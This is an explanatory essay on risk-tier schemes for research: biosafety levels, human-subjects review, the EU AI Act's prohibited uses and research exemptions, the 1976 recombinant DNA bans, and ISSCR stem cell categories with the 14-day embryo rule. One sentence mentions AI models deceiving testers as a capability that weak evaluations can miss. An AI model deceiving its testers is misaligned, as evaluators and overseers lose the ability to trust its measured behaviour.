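# Risk tiers for research, and whether some research should be prohibited

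## How research is sorted into risk tiers

A risk tier is a class of research defined in advance and tied to a fixed set of controls. Laboratories that handle germs use tiers, and so do the boards that review experiments on people. Tiers let them match the level of caution to the risk. A student growing a harmless strain of bacteria does not need an air-supplied suit, and a review board does not need to meet over a questionnaire about eating habits. Most schemes stop at very strict controls, but a few end in a prohibited tier, for work that no safeguard or review can make permissible under the current rules. Biologists have argued since the 1970s about whether to have such a tier and what to put in it. Lawmakers and AI researchers now have much the same argument about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

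### The parts of a tiered scheme

Anyone designing a tiered scheme has to decide five things. The first is what to classify, which could be an organism, a procedure, a whole project or a finished product. The second is the criterion for placing work in a tier, such as the material, the technique, the expected result or the scale. The other three are which controls apply to each tier, which person or body assigns work to a tier, and how work moves up or down as people learn more.

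The expected result is usually the most troublesome criterion, because it is a forecast and two competent people may disagree about it. An inspector can check the material, the technique and the scale before the research starts.

### Biosafety levels

Biosafety levels are probably the best-known tiers in science. They run from 1 to 4, and each level adds controls to those of the level below. The table combines a short training lesson from the CDC, the US public health agency, with *Biosafety Levels*, a page from ASPR, the federal office that prepares for health emergencies.

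| Level | Agents | Main controls | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | Standard good practice, surfaces that are easy to clean | Harmless strains of *E. coli* |
| 2 | Moderate hazard through swallowing, inhalation or skin contact | Self-closing doors that lock, eyewash stations, equipment to decontaminate waste | *Staphylococcus aureus* |
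| 3 | Serious or lethal disease through the air | All experiments in ventilated cabinets or sealed enclosures, air that flows into the laboratory | The tuberculosis bacterium |
| 4 | High risk of airborne, life-threatening infection with no vaccine or therapy | Gas-tight cabinets or full-body suits with their own air, an isolated zone or separate building, tightly controlled access | Ebola and Marburg viruses |

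Biosafety level 4 sets the conditions for working with agents that often kill and for which medicine has few treatments. It requires a safer building and more training. There is no level 5 for experiments that nobody should do, so a government that wants to forbid one has to use some other means. This matters beyond biology because AI companies later borrowed the numbered levels for their own safety frameworks.

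Who assigns the risk tier varies by country. The Health and Safety Executive's *The Approved List of biological agents* (2026) sorts agents into four hazard groups for British workplace law. An expert committee prepares the list and weighs how likely an agent is to cause disease, how likely the infection is to spread to the community, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. Each hazard group corresponds to a containment level, so work with a Group 3 bacterium normally takes place in a Level 3 laboratory. The American counterpart, the CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is advisory. Its foreword says it is not intended as regulation but acknowledges that some people use it that way. The manual's core principle is a risk assessment of each protocol.

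There is disagreement about whether the level should depend on the agent alone or also on the procedure. Matching the level to the agent is simple, but the same agent can be much more dangerous in one procedure than in another. For *Orientia tsutsugamushi*, the bacterium that causes scrub typhus, the fifth edition of the American manual recommended level 2 for blood tests and for staining slides, and level 3 for growing the organism or dissecting infected animals, according to *Biosafety and biosecurity requirements for Orientia spp. diagnosis and research*. A draft of the WHO's current laboratory manual called it a misconception that an agent's risk group directly determines the laboratory's level, since the procedure and the competence of the staff also matter.

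Cena-Diez (2026), in *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment*, compared ten biosafety documents from the WHO, the United States, the European Union and Spain, and found support in all ten for the principle that the agent should not automatically determine the biosafety level. The test was lenient, because it counted implicit agreement. British practice still starts from the agent and then makes exceptions. For certain Group 3 agents that do not normally infect people through the air, a laboratory may drop some physical containment measures but must keep the same standard of training and supervision.

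Agents can move between tiers. In its March 2026 list, the Health and Safety Executive moved SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, down to Group 2. In 2023 it reclassified three viruses, including the one that causes Kyasanur Forest disease, after new advice about vaccines. A laboratory that believes its strain is weaker than the listed agent can reclassify it locally, but the regulator must normally agree first that the risk assessment is good enough.

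### Review of research on human subjects

American rules for research on people sort projects by how much review they need. The main federal regulation, the Common Rule, relies on institutional review boards, which are committees of scientists and lay people that most universities and hospitals run.

Exempt research falls into listed categories, such as studies of ordinary classroom teaching and many anonymous surveys of adults. Most of the regulation's requirements do not apply to it, though some categories still need a limited check. Expedited review covers projects that pose no more than minimal risk and use procedures on a published list. The chair or an experienced member can approve such a project alone, but only the full board can reject it. All other research goes to a meeting of the full board, where a majority of the members present must approve it.

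These tiers are based mostly on the expected harm to the participant. Minimal risk means the probability and size of the harm are no greater than people meet in daily life or in routine medical and psychological examinations. To approve a study, the board must find its risks reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, including the value of the knowledge. A board can therefore reject a particular study, but none of the three review tiers is for projects that nobody may propose.

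The Common Rule also deliberately excludes the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from a study from the risks a board should weigh. A study that treats its volunteers impeccably can therefore pass easily even if it produces a dangerous result. Biosafety levels likewise protect staff and neighbours from what is in the laboratory but do not address what a reader might do with the published paper. Several of the hardest disputes about prohibition concern these effects of using research results.

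### What "not allowed" can mean

People use the word "ban" for several arrangements that differ in whom they bind and how they end.

- Work may be illegal. A state forbids it and can punish anyone within its jurisdiction, whoever pays for the work. A laboratory across the border is free to continue unless its own government acts.
- Work may be unfunded. Under a funding ban a government will not pay for it, which does not by itself make the work illegal. The United States treats some research on dangerous pathogens this way, and a company or a private donor can fall outside such a rule altogether.
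- A professional code may bar it. A scientific society declares the work unacceptable, and the pressure comes through journals, employers and colleagues. Nobody goes to prison, and someone who does not care about reputation can ignore the code.
- A moratorium may halt it until a set date or until a stated condition is met. Much then depends on whether the condition is clear and on who judges that it has been met. A vague condition can turn a pause into a permanent stop without anyone having decided on one.
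- Work may need special approval. It is off limits by default, but a named authority can permit it. Under the US rules, some studies on children that an ordinary board cannot approve may still go ahead if the health secretary consents after consulting experts and the public.

Research falls into a strictly prohibited tier only if a rule bars it and no one can grant permission. That rule need not be a law, since a professional code can contain an absolute ban, and a criminal statute may allow licences. Several restrictions can also apply to the same experiment, which may be lawful but ineligible for public money and contrary to a professional code.

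### Banned uses and exempt research in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also illustrates the difference between forbidding a use and forbidding the research behind it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) describe four categories of risk. The Act prohibits practices that pose an unacceptable risk, imposes detailed requirements for high risk, requires that people be told certain things for transparency risk, and leaves minimal or no risk unregulated.

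The top category originally held eight practices, including harmful manipulation, some forms of social scoring, predicting from profiling alone that a person will commit a crime, building face databases by indiscriminate scraping, and reading employees' emotions at work. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added two more, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They concern AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

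The Act prohibits placing these systems on the market, putting them into service or using them, but not building them. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system is placed on the market or put into service. Other EU law, such as data protection law, still applies.

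The examples in the European Commission's guidelines show quite a wide gap between what is prohibited in use and what is allowed in research. A company may not sell a system that harms people through subliminal manipulation, but scientists may study how people respond to subliminal or deceptive stimuli from an AI, and developers may experiment with techniques that would count as manipulative in a consumer product. The research exclusion does not extend to testing outside the laboratory. If a town recruits volunteers and tries out live facial recognition on its streets during carnival, it must follow the Act's rules for such systems or use one of the Act's special testing regimes. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but on this point they follow the text closely. The 2026 amendment takes the same approach. According to its recitals, the new prohibitions should not stop providers from developing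 the technical ability to generate images.

A developer can lose the exemption without selling the system, because "putting into service" includes supply for the developer's own use. The European Commission gives the example of a public authority that builds a fraud-scoring system in-house and then deploys it. A company that uses its own AI for its intended purpose in daily operations may therefore fall under the Act.

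Even in the "unacceptable" category, some rules work more like conditions than absolute bans. Police may use real-time facial recognition in public for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted person, if a court or independent authority approves. In an emergency they can start first but must request approval within 24 hours. The provider of an image generator that is not intended to make the forbidden material complies with the new prohibitions by building in adequate safeguards.

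This design suits harms that arise when a system is used on the public. For example, a social-scoring program does not damage anyone's credit while it stays on a university computer. The design is a poor fit for research in which the experiment itself, or what it creates, is dangerous, because the prohibitions begin only after the research stage.

### Risk and unknown consequences

The Act uses a standard definition of risk, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. If an accident would kill 10,000 people and has a one-in-a-million chance of happening in a year, the expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year. If several accidents are possible, an assessor adds up their expected tolls. A designer can then set the boundaries between tiers at chosen values, or use rough categories such as "unlikely to spread" instead of numbers,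 as biosafety committees do.

Unknown consequences are different because nobody can estimate the possible outcomes, or their probabilities, well enough to compare risk with benefit. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight similarly distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. Suppose experts on the accident above can agree only that its yearly chance is between one in a billion and one in a thousand. The expected toll is then between 0.00001 and 10 deaths a year, a range that could cover every tier in a scheme. If they cannot even list the ways things might go wrong, they cannot calculate an expected toll.

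Biosafety rules generally put an agent in the higher risk tier when its risk is uncertain. Under the Health and Safety Executive's guidance, a scientist must not assume that a new agent is harmless and should choose the higher group if unsure between two. Any unlisted virus isolated from humans starts in at least Group 2. Florida State University's *BSL-4* guidance places agents with a close antigenic relationship to level 4 agents (roughly, those that look similar to the immune system) at level 4 until there are enough data to justify a lower level.

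These defaults work because scientists usually know something about the agent they are classifying. A new virus usually has known relatives, and a scientist hesitating between two risk groups has already ruled out the others. Choosing the higher group also assumes that the highest tier is good enough if the guess proves wrong. The defaults don't settle what to do with an agent that has no close relative or might escape the best containment available. The work must then be done under the strictest controls or not at all, and the tier system has no rule for choosing between the two. Refusing the work often prevents scientists from collecting the data that would justify a lower tier.

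### Training runs, capabilities and techniques

This problem takes a particular form in AI because of how developers make models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determines how a program turns an input into an output. In a training run, which often lasts weeks or months, computers repeatedly feed the model data or tasks, score its outputs and adjust the parameters slightly to improve the score. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

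The techniques are the developer's choices about how to train the model: its structure, the data, the scoring method, and how much of the work to hand to other AI models. The capabilities are what the finished model can do, such as write software, plan an experiment or deceive a tester. A developer knows the techniques, at least in outline, before training begins. It can forecast capabilities from earlier models, but it has to test the new one to find out, and a poor test can miss an ability. Techniques alone don't determine capabilities, because the same techniques with more compute can produce a far more capable model. Different techniques can also produce similar capabilities.

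## Recombinant DNA: the prohibited experiments of 1976

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. By 1974 they could take a gene from a toad, attach it to a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own) and put it into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which then copied the toad gene every time it divided. Nobody had seen this do any harm, but strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease, so a dangerous gene might spread far beyond the laboratory. American biologists responded with a voluntary pause, which led in 1976 to a list of prohibited experiments that was gone by 1982.

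### The halt of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter in *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). They asked colleagues around the world to hold off from two types of experiment. One was to give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry. The other was to join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. Many animal cells contain sequences like those of tumour viruses, so the scientists also asked for careful thought, but not a pause, before experiments with ordinary animal DNA.

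The signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the halt could prevent some worthwhile experiments. The moratorium would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading, and people could have argued for years about whether that had happened. But the signatories called for an international meeting early in 1975, which in practice gave the halt an end date. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

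The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. The 150 participants, most of them scientists, agreed that most of the work should restart, with safeguards. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, wrote that the effectiveness of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They described four levels of containment, for minimal, low, moderate and high risk, and assigned kinds of experiment to each. Work with bacteria that already exchange genes in nature needed little more than the routine procedures of a hospital laboratory. New combinations of bacterial DNA needed at least the low-risk level. DNA from animal viruses generally needed a moderate-risk laboratory and bacteria that multiply poorly outside it. They conceded that estimates of risk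 would be "difficult and intuitive at first".

Matching containment to risk only works if some available containment is good enough. Berg and colleagues judged that none was good enough for three kinds of experiment, and recommended that nobody do them yet: cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of culture with recombinants that could make harmful products. They based this judgment on the bacteria, plasmids and facilities available in 1975, so better containment could in principle make these experiments acceptable.

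### Physical and biological containment

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines. NIH (1976) announced the guidelines on 23 June, described them as stricter than Asilomar's, and applied them to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. Anyone who broke them could lose NIH funding. The prohibited list was not binding on anyone else, though several other federal agencies soon adopted the guidelines for the research they funded.

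Physical containment had four levels, P1 to P4, much like today's biosafety levels. P1 meant good technique on an open bench, and P2 added restricted access and safety cabinets for procedures that produce a fine spray. In a P3 laboratory, air flowed inwards and all work with open vessels took place in cabinets. P4 required a separate building or a sealed zone, with air locks, showers and treatment of all exhaust air and liquid waste.

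The newer idea was biological containment, which meant using bacteria that would die if they escaped. It had three levels, named after *E. coli* K-12, a strain that laboratories had kept for decades.

- EK1 was ordinary K-12 with plasmids that can't arrange their own transfer to other bacteria.
- EK2 was a genetically crippled version. Under conditions like those in nature, no more than one host cell in 100 million could keep the foreign DNA going. If a worker accidentally swallowed a thousand such cells, the expected number to do so would be about 0.00001.
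- EK3 was an EK2 system whose weakness researchers had also confirmed in animals, including humans or other primates.

Every permitted experiment was assigned a physical containment level (P) and a biological containment level (EK), so that if one barrier failed, the other could still contain the organism. By January 1977 NIH had certified only a few EK2 systems, and nobody had submitted an EK3 system for certification. Some experiments that the guidelines formally allowed could therefore not be done.

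### The prohibited list

Maxine Singer, one of the Asilomar organisers, explained the scheme to other biologists in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1977). She acknowledged an argument that P4 together with strong biological containment would hold even the most dangerous recombinants. The guidelines still deferred six classes of experiment because the damage could be so large if containment failed.

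- DNA from dangerous pathogens, such as the smallpox virus and *Brucella* bacteria, from the riskier cancer viruses, or from cells known to carry any of these. NIH assumed that a recombinant might be more dangerous than its most dangerous parent, and these parents were bad enough already.
- Genes for very powerful toxins, such as botulinum toxin and snake venom. A bacterium with the gene might make the toxin, possibly inside a person.
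- Recombinants of plant pathogens that were likely to be more virulent or to attack more species.
- The deliberate release of any recombinant organism, since release gives up containment altogether. An earlier draft would have allowed release after tests that left no reasonable doubt of safety. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, removed that option because he did not expect a universally welcome organism any time soon.
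- Drug resistance in microbes not known to acquire it naturally, if it could spoil a drug's use in medicine or farming. Most foreign genes are a burden to a bacterium, but a resistance gene helps it survive wherever people use the drug.
- Cultures of more than 10 litres with recombinants known to make harmful products, because a larger volume contains more organisms that could escape.

The first five classes were a strictly prohibited tier, since the guidelines gave nobody the power to permit them. The ban on large cultures was looser because NIH's advisory committee could make exceptions for work of direct benefit to society. Fredrickson also wrote that NIH could change the rule on release once the benefits, particularly for agriculture, were close.

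Singer found the British and American guidelines broadly similar, with somewhat stricter definitions for British laboratories at the lower levels of physical containment. However, the British report did not specifically prohibit any experiment.

### Classifying an experiment with pigeon DNA

Suppose a team in 1977 wants to study a pigeon gene by growing it in *E. coli* K-12.

1. The team checks the prohibited list. If it knows that its pigeons carry psittacosis, a bird disease that people can catch, it has to stop, because the agent is on the list of dangerous pathogens. Healthy pigeons pass.
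2. It looks up the source of the DNA. Cutting up all of a pigeon's DNA and inserting the mixture is a "shotgun" experiment, which may carry unknown genes. For birds this requires P3 and EK2. Primate DNA would usually need P4 and EK2, because its genes are more likely to act in people and its viruses to infect them.
3. The team could purify the gene first. If the wanted fragment makes up at least 99% of the DNA by weight and contains no harmful genes, the team may drop one step on either scale, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1.
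4. If it starts with the shotgun mixture instead, it can later pick out a clone, a population of cells descended from one cell. Once it has characterised the clone rigorously and has good evidence that it is harmless, the requirement falls to P2 and EK1.

A team could qualify for a lower containment level by learning more about its material, but this did not apply to anything on the prohibited list. Someone with DNA from the smallpox virus could not purify a harmless fragment and then ask to work with it at P4, because the rule covered any portion of the virus's DNA.

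### Evidence on the risk

The guidelines rested on very little data. NIH's own account, the *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), acknowledged that its confidence came essentially from the judgment of scientists. It did contain one reassuring calculation, that a recombinant strain making up 90% of a population but growing 10% less rapidly than its natural counterpart would fall to one cell in a million after 207 generations, or less than nine days at one generation an hour. Feeding studies also found that the K-12 strain did not usually settle in the gut when people and calves swallowed billions of the bacteria.

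At a public meeting on the draft in February 1976, Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, proposed testing the most hazardous experiments in P4 laboratories to settle the argument. The virologist Wallace Rowe said that the risks were real and needed testing, according to comments collected in the *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Rowe and his colleague Malcolm Martin then ran the best-known test, which examined one of the fears behind the 1974 letter, that a gut bacterium carrying the genes of a tumour virus could infect an animal with the virus.

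They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily, causes tumours in newborn rodents and is not known to infect people. As a baseline, they first needed to know how infectious bare viral DNA was without any bacteria. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) found that injected DNA was roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting mice than whole virus particles. It still infected them at doses between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram. Mice that ate microgram quantities, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected.

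In the main experiments, the team put the complete polyoma genome into weakened *E. coli* and fed the live bacteria to mice or injected the bacteria into them. No mouse caught polyoma. Some mice were infected when the researchers injected recombinant DNA or bacterial viruses containing two copies of the polyoma genome end to end, without the bacteria, but these were far less infectious than polyoma itself. Most biologists took this as good news. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon disagreed in *Nature* in December 1979, and other critics also thought the results fell far short of showing a lack of risk.

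The experiment is fairly strong evidence against the specific fear it tested, because the animals were highly susceptible and the bacteria carried everything the virus needed. But polyoma DNA was never on the prohibited list, since the 1976 rules allowed this work at P4 with EK2. The experiment provides almost no evidence about botulinum toxin, drug resistance or release into a field. The case for relaxing the rules on those depended more on what was known about K-12 and on the growing number of experiments that had gone well.

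### From prohibition to special approval

Fredrickson wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months the guidelines clearly needed revision. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who could have told them how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic germ. But NIH had included no procedure for revising the guidelines, and even small changes to a project needed its prior approval. The agency also had to deal with an environmental law designed for dams and highways. One lawsuit tried to stop all recombinant DNA research, and another tried to stop the polyoma study, which was meant to measure the risk. A court refused to block the study in March 1978.

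The committee began revising the guidelines in January 1977, and the new rules took effect on 2 January 1979. They exempted many experiments, lowered containment for others and included a procedure for continual revision. They kept a list of prohibited experiments but let the director grant exceptions after committee review and public comment, so a prohibited experiment could already go ahead with special approval. In April 1982 NIH dropped the list and moved the experiments that still caused concern into categories that needed advance approval.

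In the 1980s, researchers wanted to clone part of the diphtheria toxin gene to make a toxin that would attack only cells with a receptor for a particular hormone. This would have clearly violated the 1976 rules. They asked for the lowest containment level. An NIH panel endorsed the project six to none but wanted level 2 containment with level 3 practices, according to the Pink Sheet, a drug-industry newsletter. Related work led to denileukin diftitox, a cancer drug based on diphtheria toxin, which US regulators approved in 1999.

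The current guidelines have several tiers. The strictest covers what NIH calls "major actions", which both its director and the institution's biosafety committee must approve. Temple University's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Guidelines* give the main example, the transfer of drug resistance that could make a disease harder to control. The next tier needs approval from NIH staff and the local committee. It includes genes for toxins with a median lethal dose below 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. NIH's *FAQ's on Toxin Experiments* explain that NIH leaves the federal decision on some of these, including botulinum toxin, to the CDC. Experiments that transfer genes into people need the local committee's approval, as does much other work. The lowest tiers are experiments that only need to be registered when they begin and those that are exempt.

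The table follows the main classes from the first letter to the present.

| Experiment | 1974 letter | Asilomar 1975 | NIH 1976 | Today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal-virus DNA in bacteria | Deferred | Moderate-risk containment | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 | Mostly exempt for mild viruses in K-12 |
| DNA from highly dangerous pathogens | No separate rule | Deferred | Prohibited | Local committee |
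| Genes for potent toxins | Deferred for bacteria without them | Deferred | Prohibited | NIH staff and local committee |
| Drug resistance that could spoil treatment | Deferred | Moderate- or high-risk containment | Prohibited | NIH director and local committee |
| Release into the environment | No rule | No rule | Prohibited | Environmental and farming regulators |
| Over 10 litres with harmful products | No rule | Deferred | Prohibited, with exceptions | Local committee |

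Drug resistance experiments have had the oddest regulatory history. The 1974 group deferred them, Asilomar allowed some of them, NIH prohibited them a year later, and they are now in the strictest remaining tier. The judgments about toxins and resistance have lasted much better than the fear of animal viruses.

### Was the caution necessary?

Many biologists came to think that the prohibitions were not warranted. Recombinant bacteria have not caused any known epidemic, and there were biological reasons to expect this. The 1977 Harvard Crimson article *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain* pointed out that very few bacterial species can cause disease, and that those species differ from harmless ones in several traits, such as the dose needed to infect someone and where they settle in the body. One added gene is unlikely to supply all of these traits. Fredrickson allowed that people might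 one day see the affair as "a social aberration".

The good safety record doesn't prove much by itself, because nobody working under the guidelines was doing the riskiest experiments. The ban doesn't deserve credit for that record either, since most of the permitted work also turned out to be harmless. The stronger criticism is that specialists in infectious disease already knew some of the reassuring facts in 1975, but the molecular biologists had largely failed to ask them. A better-informed committee might have prohibited fewer experiments.

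Still, a temporary ban seems a reasonable response to what the scientists knew. They said from the start that the deferrals depended on current knowledge and containment, most of the field kept working, and the outright bans lasted less than three years. Fredrickson, who had more reason than most to regret the episode, thought uncertainty about risk was a compelling reason for caution and that scientists should respond the same way next time. The mistake was revising the rules too slowly. They were meant to be reviewed at least once a year, but they stayed practically unchanged for two and a half years while the evidence changed. The British example also suggests that case-by-case review might have provided about the same safety without a prohibited tier.

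### Misuse, the public and the 2025 meeting

The Asilomar statement by Berg and colleagues covered only accidents, and Berg later acknowledged that biological warfare and the genetic alteration of people had not been on the agenda. Containment levels offer little protection against someone who releases a germ on purpose, but NIH gave deliberate misuse one paragraph in 1976. It relied on a legal opinion that the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibited making recombinant DNA for weapons. The Soviet Union had joined that treaty and was secretly starting a weapons programme that used genetic engineering.

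The public was largely missing from Asilomar too. Besides the scientists, 16 press representatives and four lawyers attended. When the chairman of NIH's advisory committee telephoned in December 1975 to report that the rules were ready, Fredrickson said he wanted a public hearing, and the chairman returned to his colleagues visibly deflated. Many scientists resented the decision. Fredrickson thought openness was the only way to reduce the tension, although he also blamed overreaction and exploitation by opponents for much of the later trouble. The revision that took effect in 1979 gave the committee more members from outside science.

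In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. The organisers made pathogen research and biological weapons one of the main themes, and invited ethicists, lawyers, security specialists and artists as well as biologists. Participants spoke openly about how narrow the first agenda had been. They published a collection of separate appeals, which they called entreaties, instead of trying, as the 1975 group had, to agree on a single set of rules.

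## Stem cell and embryo research: work not yet allowed and work never allowed

NIH dropped its list of prohibited recombinant DNA experiments after six years, but stem cell scientists still keep a list of prohibited work in their field. The list is part of the guidelines of their professional body, the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), and it separates work that nobody should do yet from work that nobody should ever do. The ISSCR (2025) reports nearly 5,000 members in more than 80 countries and writes for researchers, journal editors, funders and regulators. Its guidelines are a professional code, with legal force only where a government adopts similar rules.

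### The ISSCR categories

The table follows the ISSCR's current text, *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025). An embryo model is a three-dimensional structure that researchers grow from stem cells to imitate an early embryo.

| Category | Oversight | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1A | Exempt from specialised review | Routine work with stem cell lines, turning adult cells back into stem cells, most organoids (small tissues that behave like an organ) |
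| 1B | Reportable, normally without further review | Growing eggs or sperm from stem cells without trying to fertilise them, adding human stem cells to animal embryos that stay in the dish |
| 2 | Specialised review and approval first | Studying donated IVF embryos for up to 14 days, creating embryos for research, editing embryos in the dish, all embryo models |
| 3A | Not permitted at present | Starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, using eggs or sperm made from stem cells to have a child |
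| 3B | Prohibited | Reproductive cloning, putting an embryo model into a uterus, putting a human embryo into an animal's uterus |

Reviewers of Category 2 research must include scientists, ethicists, people who know the local law, and members of the public with no tie to the institution. They ask whether the scientific reason is compelling, whether other material would work, and whether the team is using as few embryos as possible.

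The category depends more on what researchers intend to do with the material than on the material itself. Eggs grown from stem cells are in 1B while they stay unfertilised. They move to Category 2 if a team fertilises them to study the embryos, and to 3A if anyone intends to use them to produce a baby. Transferring an embryo to a uterus is usually not allowed. Under Category 2, however, doctors may transfer one to a woman's uterus after mitochondrial replacement, which moves the mother's nuclear DNA into a donor's egg so that the child does not inherit a disease carried in the DNA outside the nucleus.

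### The difference between "not yet" and "never"

The ISSCR has different reasons for the two halves of Category 3. It puts work in 3A because the methods are currently unsafe or raise unresolved ethical issues, though it accepts that there may be good reasons to do the work later. The main example is heritable genome editing, which means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos and then using them to start a pregnancy, so that the child's descendants can inherit the change. For a few couples, correcting a harmful gene may be the only way to have a healthy child who is genetically theirs. Before anyone tries, the ISSCR wants clearer science, more evidence of safety and a wider consensus on the ethics.

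Category 3A is therefore a moratorium with conditions, although the ISSCR does not set a threshold for any of them or say who decides whether they have been met. In the meantime, it allows researchers to edit embryos in a dish under Category 2, partly because the results would help people decide whether to lift the moratorium.

The ISSCR puts experiments in category 3B because of a broad international consensus that they lack a compelling scientific rationale or are widely considered unethical. Safety is not a criterion, so a safe method of cloning would not by itself make cloning a child acceptable. Because the prohibition rests on consensus, which can change, "never" means only for as long as the consensus lasts. The ISSCR has already removed one kind of experiment from the prohibited list, the culture of human embryos for more than 14 days.

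### Where the 14-day limit came from

The 14-day rule requires researchers to stop growing an embryo 14 days after fertilisation or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. The streak is a line of cells that marks where the body's main axis will form. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), the rule is usually credited to two committees: an American advisory board that reported in 1979 and a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock that reported in 1984. Parliament put the limit into British law in 1990.

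Warnock's committee considered the embryo's ability to feel pain, which is absent at that stage, and its individuation, the point after which it normally can't split into twins and so becomes one definite individual. The committee wanted to allow some research while giving the embryo some protection, and did not think that an embryo suddenly acquires moral status on day 14. Warnock also wanted a limit that inspectors could enforce, and pointed out that "everyone can count up to 14", according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*.

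In the 1980s nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than five or six days. *The regulation of scientific developments part 2* (2022), a discussion paper for the HFEA, the British fertility regulator, describes the limit as having been "in one sense theoretical" when it was introduced. The limit became a practical one in 2016, when teams at Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York reported growing embryos up to the limit and then destroying them.

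The ISSCR revised its guidelines five years later and removed longer culture from its list of prohibited activities, as Servick reported in *Stem cell guidelines open door to more permissive research on human embryos* (2021). The ISSCR now asks national academies, funders and regulators to lead a public discussion. If a country's public broadly supports longer culture and its law allows it, specialised reviewers may consider individual projects.

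There is still some disagreement about whether anyone could grow an embryo past day 14. The ISSCR's text describes it as technically infeasible, in a passage from 2021. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics thinks it has probably been possible for almost ten years, and the HFEA calls it increasingly possible. Researchers in Britain can't legally test this.

### Arguments for moving the limit and for keeping it

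In 2024 the HFEA recommended that researchers be able to apply, case by case, to culture embryos for up to 28 days. This would need a change in the law, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The proposed limit is 28 days because from about that age researchers can sometimes study tissue donated after a miscarriage or termination. They have almost no way to observe the two weeks before that, when early organs begin to form, so the research might help explain miscarriages, heart defects and spina bifida.

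Norcross, who directs the British charity Progress Educational Trust, adds that the current limit discourages projects that come close to day 14, so an extension would help research on younger embryos too. It would also let scientists learn more from each embryo. British patients donated about 17,000 embryos to research in 2004 but only 675 in 2019.

Opponents reply that scientists have been able to study the second week only since 2016 and still have plenty to learn from it. Nobody knows how closely an embryo in a dish would resemble one in the uterus by the fourth week. If it developed abnormally, it might reveal little about miscarriage. Some people also fear that each extension would make the next one harder to refuse. Supporters of an extension answer that the limit was always a place to stop and think, and that reviewing it openly is responsible policy.

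Two of Warnock's original reasons for the 14-day rule are also compatible with a 28-day limit, since an embryo still can't feel pain at 28 days and an inspector can check either limit as easily. The individuation argument doesn't support the extension. Twinning may happen as late as day 21 in very rare cases, according to *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule for embryo experimentation*, a MercatorNet opinion piece against the change, but even that is before day 28. Anyone who accepted the 14-day rule because of individuation therefore has no obvious reason to accept the new one. People who believe that an embryo has full moral status from conception object to both.

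The British public seems fairly open to extending the limit. In a 2017 YouGov poll of 1,740 people, 48% favoured an extension to 28 days, 19% wanted to keep the current limit, 10% wanted to ban embryo research and 23% did not know.

I would not read much into the rule's first three decades of good compliance, because nobody was able to break it.

In 2016, scientists became able to name experiments that the 14-day limit was stopping, though the embryo itself had not changed. The ISSCR dropped its prohibition within five years. Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, argued in *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo* that scientific possibility is not a sufficient reason to change the law but does force people to ask whether it should change.

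The laws have lasted longer than the professional rule. The British limit was still 14 days in December 2026, while the Nuffield Council was consulting the public on possible replacements in *Public dialogue* (2026). In November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research but kept the 14-day limit, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026). The main value of setting a limit early may be that scientists who want to go further have to persuade lawmakers before they do the experiment, as they now must in Britain.

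### Embryo models and ectogenesis

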